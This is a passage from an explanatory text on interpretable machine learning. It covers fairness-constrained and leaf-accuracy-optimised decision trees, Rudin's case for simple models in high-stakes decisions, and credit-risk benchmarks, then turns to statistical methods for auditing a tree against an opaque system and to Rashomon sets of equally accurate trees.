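A constraint can also limit how differently a tree treats groups of people. Leaving race or sex out of the data does not achieve this, because other features, such as a postcode, can carry much of the same information. Jo and colleagues give the solver each person's group during training and limit the gap between groups. The finished tree doesn't have to include a question about the group. They use five measures of fairness, which look like this for a lender:

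| Measure | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of applicants approved |
| Conditional statistical parity | The share approved among applicants who are alike in a legitimate respect, such as income |
| Predictive equality | The share approved among those who would default |
| Equal opportunity | The share approved among those who would repay |
| Equalized odds | Both of the last two shares |

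Fairness measures can conflict. A tree that predicts every loan correctly satisfies equalized odds, because in both groups it approves everyone who would repay and nobody who would default. But if 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other would repay, its approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, which violates statistical parity. Someone therefore has to choose between the measures before the search for a tree begins.

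In practice, Jo and colleagues allow a small gap, δ. For statistical parity between groups 1 and 2, the constraint is

|approved₁ / *n*₁ − approved₂ / *n*₂| ≤ δ

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. The solver has a variable for each person and leaf that equals 1 if the person ends up there with an approval and 0 otherwise. The approval rate is the sum of these variables divided by a fixed number, so the constraint amounts to two linear inequalities, which standard solvers can handle. With 100 people in each group and δ = 0.05, a tree that approves 60 people in one group has to approve between 55 and 65 in the other. If there are more than two groups, the limit applies to every pair. An auditor can use the same measures to look for unfairness in someone else's system, but here they restrict which tree the program may return.

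A tree with a single leaf makes the same prediction for everyone, so its gap is zero on all five measures. The solver can therefore always find a tree that satisfies the constraint. The important question is how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

Jo and colleagues tested trees of depth one to three on three datasets, comparing racial groups in the COMPAS data, women and men in US census data on income, and people aged 25 or younger with older people in German credit data. They varied δ between 0.01 and 0.55 and measured accuracy and gaps on a held-out quarter of each dataset. On the COMPAS data, accuracy ranged from 55 percent, little better than a coin toss, to 68 percent, and the gaps ranged from 0 to 25 points. Unlike the other methods in the comparison, the trees could consistently reach gaps of less than 5 points. At the same gap, they were on average 1.6 to 2.8 points more accurate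 than three versions of a greedy method that accounts for discrimination.

The best of the more complex models, such as random forests and neural networks, were on average 4.2 points more accurate than the trees at the same gap. This average covers only the gaps that both kinds of model reached. It measures the accuracy lost by using a small tree instead of a complex model, not the accuracy lost by making a model fairer. On the COMPAS data, one neural network was about 3 points more accurate than the depth-two trees, but there were no results for it with gaps below 15 points.

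The search is slow. Finding a tree of depth two took about 50 minutes on average for the COMPAS data and more than two hours for the census data, even though the researchers trained on only 2,700 of the roughly 30,000 census records. At depth three, almost every search hit the three-hour time limit. The trees found by then satisfy the fairness constraint on the training data, but more accurate trees may also satisfy it.

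### Fairness beyond the training data

Jo and colleagues attribute the small gaps to the strict limit δ, but the solver enforces this limit only on the training data, so the gap among future applicants can be larger.

Suppose a tree approves exactly 250 of the 500 people in each of two groups, so the measured gap is zero. If these people are a random sample of future applicants, the standard error of the gap is

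√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.032

The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6 points. The tree might therefore approve 50 percent of future applicants in one group and 56 percent in the other. A sample of this size is far too small to support a limit of δ = 0.01. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 19,000 people per group.

Even this margin is too optimistic for the training data, because it assumes that the tree was chosen without these people's data. The solver searches a huge number of trees for an accurate one with a small gap in this sample. Some trees have a small gap there by chance, and the search can favour them. An auditor should therefore measure the gap again on held-out data and report it with its margin.

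Measures based on error rates are even less certain because they use only some of the people in each group. If 100 people in each group defaulted, predictive equality compares two rates calculated from 100 people each, and the margin of error can be as large as 14 points. Estimates for small groups are also uncertain, so Jo and colleagues combined the few Asian and Native American defendants in the COMPAS data with the category "Other". The constraint then applies only to the combined category, and the tree could still treat one of the groups within it much worse than the rest.

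### Accuracy in every leaf

A tree can be accurate overall and treat groups equally but still be unreliable for the people in one leaf. Suppose a lender tests two trees on 1,000 applicants each:

| | Leaf with 800 people | Leaf with 150 people | Leaf with 50 people | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 90% correct | 80% correct | 52% correct | 86.6% |
| Second tree | 85% correct | 80% correct | 76% correct | 83.8% |

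The first tree performs better on average, but its predictions for applicants in its smallest leaf are hardly better than a coin toss.

In *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024) therefore judge a tree by the accuracy of its worst leaf, which they call leaf accuracy. This is 52 percent for the first tree and 76 percent for the second. In one of their examples, a leaf in a COMPAS tree predicts re-offending for defendants under 23 with up to three earlier offences. The prediction was right for 66.8 percent of such defendants in the training data and 60 percent in the test data, where the other four in ten did not re-offend. A reader could easily take the leaf for a general rule about young defendants.

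The method searches for the tree whose least accurate leaf is as accurate as possible. The solver does this by maximising a number *Q* that cannot exceed the accuracy of any leaf containing training cases. To calculate a leaf's accuracy, it gives each case an equal share of the leaf, which is 1/50 in a leaf of 50 people and 1/500 in a leaf of 500, and adds up the shares of the people classified correctly. One error therefore lowers accuracy more in a small leaf than in a large one. The tree can also be no deeper than four, which lets it fit on a sheet of A4 paper, and every leaf must contain at least 50 training cases.

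Nemecek and colleagues compared their trees with CART trees under the same limits on 23 datasets. On held-out data, their trees' worst leaf was on average 7.09 percentage points more accurate than CART's. The largest improvement was on home-equity credit data, from 48.8 to 67.2 percent. On the COMPAS data, the worst leaf's accuracy rose from 45.0 to 57.1 percent, which means CART's worst leaf was wrong more than half the time. CART's worst leaf was slightly better on three of the datasets. Their trees also lose some overall accuracy. On COMPAS, they were just under 65 percent accurate, compared with just under 67 percent for CART.

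These trees have not been proven optimal. After eight hours, the gap between the best tree found and the solver's bound still averaged about 60 percent, so much better trees might exist. Leaf accuracy is also harder to estimate than overall accuracy. For a leaf with 50 people and 67 percent accuracy, the 95 percent margin of error is about 13 percentage points. A lender promising every applicant a minimum accuracy would need larger leaves or much more data.

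A leaf with low accuracy still correctly describes what the tree does, but it gives people a poor idea of what will happen to them. This may be why the paper's earlier title used the word "validity" and the later one, *Improving the Usefulness of Decision Trees as Explanations*, used "usefulness" instead.

To recover the lost accuracy, Nemecek and colleagues also tried adding a separate model to each leaf, built with XGBoost, a program that combines many trees. These hybrids were on average only about one point less accurate than XGBoost alone, but the small tree agreed with the added models in only 62.3 percent of cases. In the rest, the hybrid's prediction differs from the one the readable path leads to, so the path no longer explains the decision.

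## Trees as baselines for opaque systems

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for comparing opaque systems with simple baselines such as a small tree. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. On structured data with meaningful features, a simple model usually predicts about as well as a complex one.
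2. Opacity is costly for the people whom a system judges and for those who use or check it.
3. Anyone who wants to use an opaque system for a high-stakes decision should therefore have to show that it is more accurate than a simple model.

Structured data here means tables in which each column, such as age or income, is informative on its own. The first step is harder to apply to photographs, sound and text, where Rudin and colleagues agree that neural networks currently have an advantage.

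### Recidivism and credit data

Rudin's main example is a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from the Broward County records. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list amounts to a very small tree, because each rule either decides a case or passes it to the next. Its rates of true and false positives on these data are similar to those of COMPAS.

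However, COMPAS is a weak baseline because experts designed it by hand. Matching it does not show that three rules can match the best complex model trained on the same records. McTavish and colleagues made this harder comparison using boosted trees, a model that adds up many small trees, each correcting errors of the earlier ones. On the COMPAS data, their single trees sometimes did better on held-out cases than a model with 100 boosted trees. In one of five test rounds, a tree with seven leaves predicted correctly for 68.9 percent of the held-out defendants, and one with nine leaves did so for 69.6 percent. Each round tests only about 1,400 people, so the margin of error for either figure is about 2.4 percentage points.

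In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition with data on about 10,500 people. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. According to Rudin, the black boxes were no more accurate than interpretable models. Her team won a prize with an additive model, which scores each feature separately and adds up the results.

Rudin also helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data. She concludes that benchmarks on fixed data understate the value of readable models. Corrected data might help an opaque model too, so a team could use a tree to clean the data and then train something more complex. In New York, though, the most accurate models the team found were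 sparse.

### Newer benchmarks

Simple models look weaker in recent benchmarks, especially in credit scoring. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods for predicting default on 14 datasets. The most accurate was TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model. Such models are pretrained on a vast number of tables, most of them artificial, and can then use the records for a new task to make predictions without further training.

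The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. TabPFN-3 averaged 0.764, and CatBoost, the best boosted-tree program, averaged 0.750. Two further experiments compare both with logistic regression, a weighted sum of features that lenders have long used as a transparent standard.

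| Loan data | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| Large datasets, 15% default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| Large datasets, 0.25% default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

With 750 loans, the simple model scores almost the same as CatBoost and 0.027 lower than TabPFN-3. On large datasets with a default rate of 15 percent, it is 0.067 behind. This substantial gap counts against Rudin's first premise, but her claim is about carefully prepared data, and these experiments used automatic preparation and default settings. An analyst could probably narrow the gap, for example by dividing income into bands so that the model can treat each band differently.

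A model can rank borrowers better and still give unrealistic probabilities. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, while the average bias of logistic regression was 0.08 points. A bank can correct such a bias afterwards if it knows about it.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested single trees, which Baesens and colleagues did not, but compared them only with other interpretable models. On 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the results of greedy trees, optimal trees and most other methods overlapped heavily, and no ranking held across datasets. Explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of additive model, had a slight advantage. On 137 datasets with numeric outcomes, they clearly outperformed trees. A tree is therefore a reasonable first baseline for predicting whether a borrower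 will default, but a poor one for predicting how much money the lender will lose.

Other studies found simple models close to complex ones in accuracy. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, but only by a limited amount.

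Tree size matters in all such comparisons. The trees that trailed complex models in Jo and colleagues' fairness experiments were at most three questions deep. Rudin and colleagues accept that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy. They deny only that interpretable models in general lose accuracy, and they count additive models and larger trees as interpretable. Someone who cites Rudin's argument to support a four-leaf tree is therefore making a stronger claim than she does.

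Opaque models also differ from each other in performance, sometimes by more than they differ from simple models. TabPFN's developers report in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) that it outperformed boosted trees on their own collection of more than 100 business and healthcare datasets, even when the boosted trees were tuned for an hour. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the boosted-tree program XGBoost beat the newer TabPFN-3 by 0.819 to 0.792 on one set of hospital records and by 0.792 to 0.759 on another, while TabPFN-3 did better on small datasets about diabetes and heart disease. Benchmarks can suggest what to expect, but finding out whether a particular system beats a tree on a particular court's cases requires testing both.

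### The costs of opacity

Rudin's second premise is about what happens when people use a system. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, which staff have to enter correctly. If they get each one wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in a defendant's record is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73 percent. For a model with three inputs, it is about 3 percent. The difference comes from the number of inputs, so a published formula with 130 inputs would have the same problem. But if people can follow the formula, a defendant is more likely to notice that a mistake affected the result.

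Opacity also makes it hard to combine a prediction with other information. The COMPAS score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves. Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. With a small tree, a judge could see that none of the questions concerned the current crime.

Rudin's third example is the air quality estimates that Google displayed during the 2018 California wildfires, which came from a company called BreezoMeter. They showed good air quality when other models showed dangerous levels and people found ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. Rudin argues that companies have too little reason to prevent such errors, because they profit from selling predictions while other people bear the consequences.

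Defenders of secrecy say it prevents people from gaming a system. Rudin replies that if people can game a system, its designers probably chose poor measures, and that improving one's credit score should require becoming more creditworthy. Real systems may not meet this ideal. For example, an applicant who knows the loan tree from the first section could wait until her missed payment was more than a year old.

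Some of these costs would disappear if companies published their formulas. Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if it were not proprietary. Disclosure might be enough for such systems. The case for replacing a system with a simpler one is stronger when its formula is too complex to follow. However, simple models don't guarantee understanding either. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* cites a study of policy decisions that found interpretable models had no inherent advantage in explainability. Rudin and colleagues claim only that such models let people decide whether or not to trust them.

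### Who has to prove what

Rudin turns her conclusion into two possible rules. The stricter rule would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that everyone can see how much accuracy the opaque model adds.

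She acknowledges that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time to build. Companies also have little reason to develop a model that anyone can copy, so she suggests paying them a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She also acknowledges that companies might abandon areas where machine learning would be useful if the stricter rule applied too broadly. Neither rule specifies how large a gain in accuracy would justify opacity, and the answer probably depends on the decision. A hospital might accept an opaque model that prevents a few more deaths, but a court also has to give defendants reasons they can challenge.

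Another problem with the weaker rule is that a company that has to report a tree's accuracy benefits if the tree is bad, and the easiest way to get a bad tree is to put little effort into building it. Both rules therefore depend on a fair test.

### How to run a fair test

The tree and the opaque system should make predictions for the same people, and neither should have been trained on those people's data. The auditor should ask the vendor whether any of the test cases were in the system's training data. If a lender knows the outcomes only for people whose loans it approved, the test can't measure how accurate either model is for applicants the lender refused.

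The tree should use only information that was available to the system at the time of the decision. A feature recorded later, such as a call from a debt collector, would give the tree an unfair advantage. Giving the tree fewer features than the system is less of a problem. If the tree still matches the system, the result is even more impressive, but if it does worse, the missing features may be the reason.

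The auditor needs data separate from the test cases to choose the size of the tree and, if the system produces a score from one to ten, the score above which it counts as predicting an arrest. Suppose an auditor tries 20 trees on 2,000 test cases and each has a true accuracy of 68 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the best of them will score about 70 percent on average, by chance. This overestimate of the tree's accuracy is smaller if the trees make similar mistakes. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) avoids it with nested cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some cases for testing and uses only the remaining ones for tuning.

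**Equal effort.** Rudin observes that tuning an algorithm can change the results more than switching to another, and that researchers tend to tune their own method better than its competitors. The choice of tree algorithm also matters, particularly when data are scarce. In *MotherTree*, Wang and Johansson (2026) trained a neural network to read a table and produce a decision tree in a single step. With at most 100 training cases, its depth-five trees averaged an AUC 0.069 higher on the TabArena benchmark than trees of the same form that another algorithm built from scratch. An auditor with few records should therefore try several tree algorithms before concluding that trees don't work.

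### A paired comparison

Suppose an auditor follows these rules and tests both models on 2,000 cases. The opaque system gets 70 percent of them right, and the tree gets 69 percent. The following table shows how often the two models are right about the same people.

| | Tree right | Tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 1,280 | 120 |
| **System wrong** | 100 | 500 |

The 1,780 cases in which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the gap. It comes entirely from the other 220, of which the system gets 120 right and the tree 100. The difference is 20 cases, or 1 percentage point. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of cases that only one model gets right and *n* is the total, the 95 percent margin of error is

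1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = 1.96 × √(220 − 0.2) / 2,000 ≈ 0.0145

The gap is therefore 1 point, give or take 1.45. The data are compatible with anything from a 0.45-point lead for the tree to a 2.45-point lead for the system.

An auditor who treated the two accuracies as results from separate groups of people would get a margin of 2.85 points, almost twice as large. The paired calculation is more precise because it removes the uncertainty that comes from some cases being harder than others for any model. It requires the system's prediction for each person, so an auditor can't use it if the vendor discloses only overall accuracy.

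The auditor should repeat the calculation for each kind of error. Two models can be equally accurate even if one model's errors are mostly detentions of people who would not have re-offended and the other's are mostly releases of people who do.

### Why no clear difference does not mean equality

The interval in the example includes zero, so the test shows no clear difference in accuracy, but the models may still differ. If the true gap is 2.45 percentage points, the tree makes 245 more mistakes than the system for every 10,000 people.

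This mistake is especially tempting with small tests. With 200 cases and the same proportions, only the system would be right in 12 cases and only the tree in 10, and the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be 4.6 points. Almost any two reasonable models would pass as equal. Baesens and colleagues similarly describe results without a significant difference as inconclusive in one of their own comparisons, which covered only seven datasets.

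To show that a tree is good enough, an auditor has to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and then check whether the whole interval lies below it. In the example, the tree passes if the limit is 3 points and fails if it is 2. If the proportions stayed the same, it would take about 4,200 cases to bring the upper end of the interval down to 2 points.

Baesens and colleagues use a related method that calculates the probability that two models are practically equivalent, meaning their AUCs are within 0.01 of each other. TabPFN-3 has a 43 percent probability of being practically equivalent to CatBoost and a 57 percent probability of being better by more than 0.01. The probability that TabPFN-3 is better rises to 87 percent when it is compared with logistic regression.

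The burden of proof can therefore decide the outcome. If the vendor in the example has to show that its system is more accurate, it fails, because the gap might be zero. If a critic has to show that the tree is at most 2 points worse, the critic fails too. Rudin's stricter rule does not settle this dispute, because it applies only when an equally accurate interpretable model exists and does not specify how certain anyone must be that one does.

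### What an optimal tree adds to the test

Suppose a greedy tree with eight leaves is correct on 64 percent of the training cases, while the opaque system, which was not trained on them, is correct on 70 percent. The vendor might say that trees are too crude for the task, and the auditor might say that a better algorithm would have found a better tree. Rudin points out that without an optimal or nearly optimal tree, it is hard to tell who is right.

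A certificate of optimality shows how much of the gap the greedy search caused. If the optimal tree with eight leaves classifies 67 percent of the training cases correctly, the search caused three points of the six-point gap. No other tree with eight leaves and the same permitted questions can do better, so the other three points must be due to the features, the size limit or the kind of model.

The auditor can then test each possible cause of the gap. If an optimal tree with 20 leaves reaches 68 percent, the eight-leaf limit accounts for one point of the gap. If adding a feature that the system uses closes the rest, the tree lacked information. A missing threshold can have the same effect as a missing feature.

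Sometimes a tree can match a complex model only if it becomes too large to read. McTavish and colleagues calculated that a depth of 15 is enough to guarantee that single trees are at least as flexible, by a standard mathematical measure, as combinations of 100 trees of depth three. A tree that deep can have 32,768 leaves. They describe their calculation as conservative, and in practice much smaller trees may be just as accurate.

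A tree can also perform badly because it is the wrong kind of model for the task. Trees need many leaves to add up many small influences, while an additive model or a points system can do this easily. Rudin gives an example of a points system that predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds or subtracts one point for each of five conditions, such as being 40 or older, and each total corresponds to a risk, ranging from 11.9 to 95.3 percent. If an optimal tree does badly, an auditor should try additive models and points systems before concluding that the task requires an opaque model.

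The figures in this example are for training data, which favour the tree because it was fitted to those cases. If the tree still performs worse, the gap on new cases is probably at least as large.

### Trees that surgeons use

Surgeons use a tree-based tool called POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) to estimate a patient's risk of death and of complications within 30 days of an emergency operation. Its developers, including Bertsimas and Dunn, trained it on almost 400,000 patients in a US surgical database. *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections* describes how surgeons use it at the bedside through a phone app, in which each question depends on the previous answer. Thousands of surgeons have downloaded the app.

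*The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) calculator* (Ribeiro, Smaniotto and colleagues, 2023) reports the first test of POTTER outside the United States, on 194 patients at a hospital in Sorocaba, Brazil. The AUC was 0.89 for deaths and 0.86 for complications, compared with 0.92 for deaths in the original US study. This is encouraging, especially since 25 of the patients had injuries, a group the developers had left out. But only 20 patients died, so the 95 percent interval for the deaths AUC runs from 0.79 to 0.98. One of POTTER's developers was also a co-author, so the test was not fully independent.

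Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that POTTER is better than the Emergency Surgery Score, an older points system that had an AUC of 0.84 for predicting deaths in an earlier study. That study involved different patients, and 0.84 lies well within POTTER's interval. Comparing both tools on the same patients would be more convincing. Ribeiro and colleagues also call for research into whether using POTTER improves patients' outcomes, which a high AUC cannot show.

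According to *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models*, POTTER's trees have hundreds of decision nodes and depths in the dozens, which makes it difficult to understand how it arrives at a risk score. A surgeon can follow the questions for one patient but cannot survey the whole model. Despite their size, the trees were less accurate than random forests. Trees this deep are far beyond what current algorithms can prove optimal, although "optimal" is part of the tool's full name.

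A tree for children's surgery comes closer to one an auditor could read in full. *A novel risk classification system for 30-day mortality in children undergoing surgery* presents a three-level tree built from records for 2012 to 2014. Every final group had to contain at least 40 children. The researchers combined groups with similar death rates into five risk levels, from under 1 percent to 38.6 percent, and compared these with deaths recorded in 2015.

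## Many different trees that predict equally well

A court that decides to use a tree still has to choose one, and many trees usually predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) traces the name to Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give entirely different accounts of the same crimes.

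The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose score is within a small margin of the best. For trees, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, use the objective *R* introduced earlier, which adds the leaf penalty to the share of errors. If *d*₀ is the optimal tree, the set contains every tree *d* with

*R*(*d*) ≤ (1 + ε) × *R*(*d*₀)

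Suppose the optimal tree scores 0.36, λ is 0.005 and ε is 0.05. The threshold is then 0.36 × 1.05 = 0.378. An eight-leaf tree belongs to the set if it misclassifies at most 33.8 percent of the training cases, and a four-leaf tree belongs if it misclassifies at most 35.8 percent. Babbar and colleagues instead add ε to the best score, which would raise the threshold to 0.41, so the same ε can define very different sets.

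The set can include different trees that always make the same predictions. In the earlier example of 100 people whose outcome depends on A and B, the set for λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 contains two trees. One splits on A and then B, and the other splits on B and then A, but both make the same prediction for everyone.

According to *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), the right ε depends on the application. The precision of the available test is a useful guide. If the margin of error is more than two percentage points, as it was for McTavish and colleagues' COMPAS trees, a one-point difference is weak evidence that one tree is better than another.

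### Finding every good tree

Xin and colleagues' algorithm, TreeFARMS, was the first to list the whole set for sparse trees. It runs GOSDT to find the best score, calculates the threshold from that score, and then searches again, pruning only partial trees whose lower bound is above the threshold. If the best score is 0.36 and the threshold is 0.378, GOSDT would prune a partial tree with a lower bound of 0.37. TreeFARMS keeps it because a tree grown from it may still score within the threshold. The algorithm saves memory by storing shared subtrees once and grouping those with equal scores.

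With λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, TreeFARMS took about three seconds on the COMPAS data and 46 seconds on Monk 2, where it found about 100 million trees. A method that samples trees at random found 488 different trees in the same 46 seconds. The number of good trees depends heavily on λ and ε. At λ = 0.005 and ε = 0.15, the COMPAS data have about a trillion, too many to store in memory.

A user of TreeFARMS has to guess an ε that gives a manageable number of trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduces SORTD, which produces trees from best score to worst, so the user can simply stop after the best 100. Suppose a split creates two groups, and lower scores are better. The two best subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40 for the left group, and 0.10 and 0.32 for the right. The best tree combines the best subtree from each side and scores 0.20.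 The next tree has to use the second-best subtree on one side, which gives 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 or 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so SORTD returns the tree with 0.42 and keeps the other for later. In the paper's experiments, SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

Other algorithms save time by accepting an incomplete list. Babbar and colleagues' RESPLIT uses their SPLIT method to choose the upper parts of the trees and TreeFARMS to fill in the rest. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that tries each possible question and quickly completes the tree below it with a nearly greedy method. If the result exceeds the threshold, PRAXIS drops the question. It therefore misses a good tree when the quick method does badly where a better completion exists.

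Heile and colleagues compared all four algorithms on trees of depth five or less, with λ = 0.02 and ε = 0.03. A dash means the algorithm needed more than 90 hours or more than 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Data | Cases | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTD | RESPLIT | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s | 7 s | 12 s | 0.1 s |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 min | 11 min | 49 s | 0.8 s |
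| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 h | 43 min | 35 s |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | – | – | – | 40 min |

On 22 datasets with a complete list of the good trees for comparison, PRAXIS found at least 98 percent of them on average, and on many datasets it found them all. No exact algorithm finished on the Higgs data, so there is no complete list to compare its results against.

RESPLIT's record is weaker. Babbar and colleagues report that all 27 of its trees for COMPAS belong to the set, but only 243 of its 460 trees for a dataset about HIV do. These counts do not show how many good trees it missed. On the Churn data, Heile and colleagues found that none of RESPLIT's trees belonged to the set, while PRAXIS found more than a million trees better than RESPLIT's best.

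### Features that every good tree uses

If an optimal tree includes a question about age, an auditor may want to know whether accurate prediction requires age. The auditor can't tell from that tree alone, since a tree without age may predict almost as well. With the whole set of good trees, the auditor can measure how important age is to each one and report the lowest and highest values. A high minimum means every good tree depends on age. A low minimum and a high maximum mean some trees depend on age and others hardly use it.

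Xin and colleagues calculated these ranges for a survey about bar coupons. How often people already went to bars was the most important variable in all the good trees. In the COMPAS data, the number of earlier offences was very important in some of the good trees.

*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a program for browsing sets of trees that predict about equally well. Its COMPAS example has 1,365 trees within 5 percent of the best score at λ = 0.01. Every tree includes a question about earlier crimes, and more than half begin with one. Only 33 use neither age nor sex. A user can filter the trees by accuracy, depth, features or the size of the smallest leaf, compare the remaining ones side by side and write down the reasons for choosing one. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary data scientist who picks one of the 33, so the example does not show how well real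 users choose.

For an auditor, the more important result may be that all 1,365 trees use earlier crimes. Criminal records partly reflect where police make arrests, and choosing a different tree from this set would not avoid that. The 33 trees that use neither age nor sex may also still treat age groups or men and women differently.

An incomplete list of good trees, even one with 98 percent of them, can't prove a claim about all of them, because a missing tree could be a counterexample. To test whether every good tree uses a particular feature with less computation than a complete list requires, an auditor can delete the feature from the data and find the optimal tree for what remains. If this tree's score is above the threshold, every good tree uses the feature. Otherwise, it is a good tree that doesn't use the feature.

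Less absolute conclusions need fewer trees. Arslan and colleagues measured a feature's importance by how much the scores worsened when they left it out. On 26 of 29 datasets, the best 100 trees gave nearly the same top five features as the best 10,000, while the single best tree did so on 19. The full ranking of features was much less stable.

### Choosing a tree for other reasons

A complete list also lets people add requirements after the search. Arslan and colleagues took the best ten million trees for several datasets and calculated each tree's gap in equal opportunity, which shows how much accuracy would be lost by choosing a tree with a smaller gap. Jo and colleagues' method requires a new search for every limit on the gap. However, a list of accurate trees may contain no tree that is fair enough, in which case the auditor needs a larger ε or a search with a constraint.

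The set can also help when people dispute the data. Suppose a defence lawyer argues that 72 of the 7,215 COMPAS records are unreliable and that the court should have left them out. Xin and colleagues prove that the optimal tree without *K* of the *n* records is already in the original set if

ε ≥ 2*K* / (*n* × *R*(*d*₀))

With a best score of 0.36, this is 144 / 2,597, or about 0.055. A list of all trees within 5.6 percent of the best score therefore contains the tree the lawyer wants, whichever 72 records are in dispute.

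A company with a thousand equally accurate trees can pick the one that looks least objectionable, or the one that favours its own interests, and truthfully say that no other tree is much more accurate. An auditor should therefore ask how the company chose its tree.

### Why noisy problems may have simple solutions

The Rashomon effect also supports Rudin's claim that simple models often match complex ones. If a problem has a great many good models, some of them are probably simple. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, add an explanation of why such problems are common. By noise they mean chance in the outcomes. Whether someone re-offends may depend on whether they happen to find a job, which no record made beforehand can show. Their argument runs as follows:

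1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. A model that is wrong about 10 percent of cases has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance reverses 20 percent of the outcomes, it is wrong about 26 percent, and the variance rises to 0.19.
2. Accuracy on the training data then becomes a less reliable guide to accuracy on new cases, especially for complex models.
3. Analysts notice this when they test their models on held-out data, so they switch to simpler ones.
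4. Good models make up a larger share of a simple class than of a complex one, because added complexity creates far more bad models than good ones.
5. With so many good models in the class, an even simpler one probably exists.

Experiments support several of these steps. Adding noise to four datasets led cross-validation to choose shallower CART trees. On 14 datasets, the share of good trees fell as the permitted depth rose from one to seven. On 12 datasets, the number of good trees tended to grow as noise increased.

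The mathematical support is weaker because the proof of the fourth step for trees assumes that every leaf of every good tree classifies many more people correctly than incorrectly. With 7,215 people and a margin of one percentage point, the difference must be at least 73 people. A leaf that classifies two thirds of its people correctly would need about 220 people to meet this assumption, and many useful leaves are smaller.

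The last step relies on the 2019 paper by Semenova and colleagues, which illustrates it with random draws. If 1 percent of complex models are good and 500 simple models are like a random sample of them, the chance that none of the 500 is good is 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent. The real share of good models is far smaller. Heile and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10^−37 percent for large Rashomon sets, so a random sample of any practical size would contain no good model.

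The paper's main theorem therefore assumes that every good complex model has a simple one close to it. It also assumes that a small change to a model changes its loss on any case only slightly. The error count does not meet this condition, because a tiny change can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, so the theorem does not directly cover trees scored by their number of errors.

Rudin herself notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that problems without noise may not show the effect to the same extent. Having more records also weakens the second step, because it makes training accuracy more reliable even when outcomes are noisy. This may help explain why logistic regression fell well behind complex models on Baesens and colleagues' large credit datasets, even though loan defaults surely involve a lot of chance.

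The argument is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it cannot prove that one exists for a particular court or bank. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest comparing several very different algorithms first, which takes little computation. If the algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large and the search worthwhile. Searching directly for an optimal tree then gives a firmer answer than the theory.

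### How much equally good trees can disagree

The noise that makes simple models competitive also allows good models to make conflicting predictions. Suppose a court has records of 100 people, and the only feature is each person's number of earlier offences.

| Earlier offences | People | Re-offended | Strict tree predicts | Lenient tree predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than three | 34 | 34 | Re-offending | Re-offending |
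| Three or fewer | 66 | 33 | Re-offending | No re-offending |

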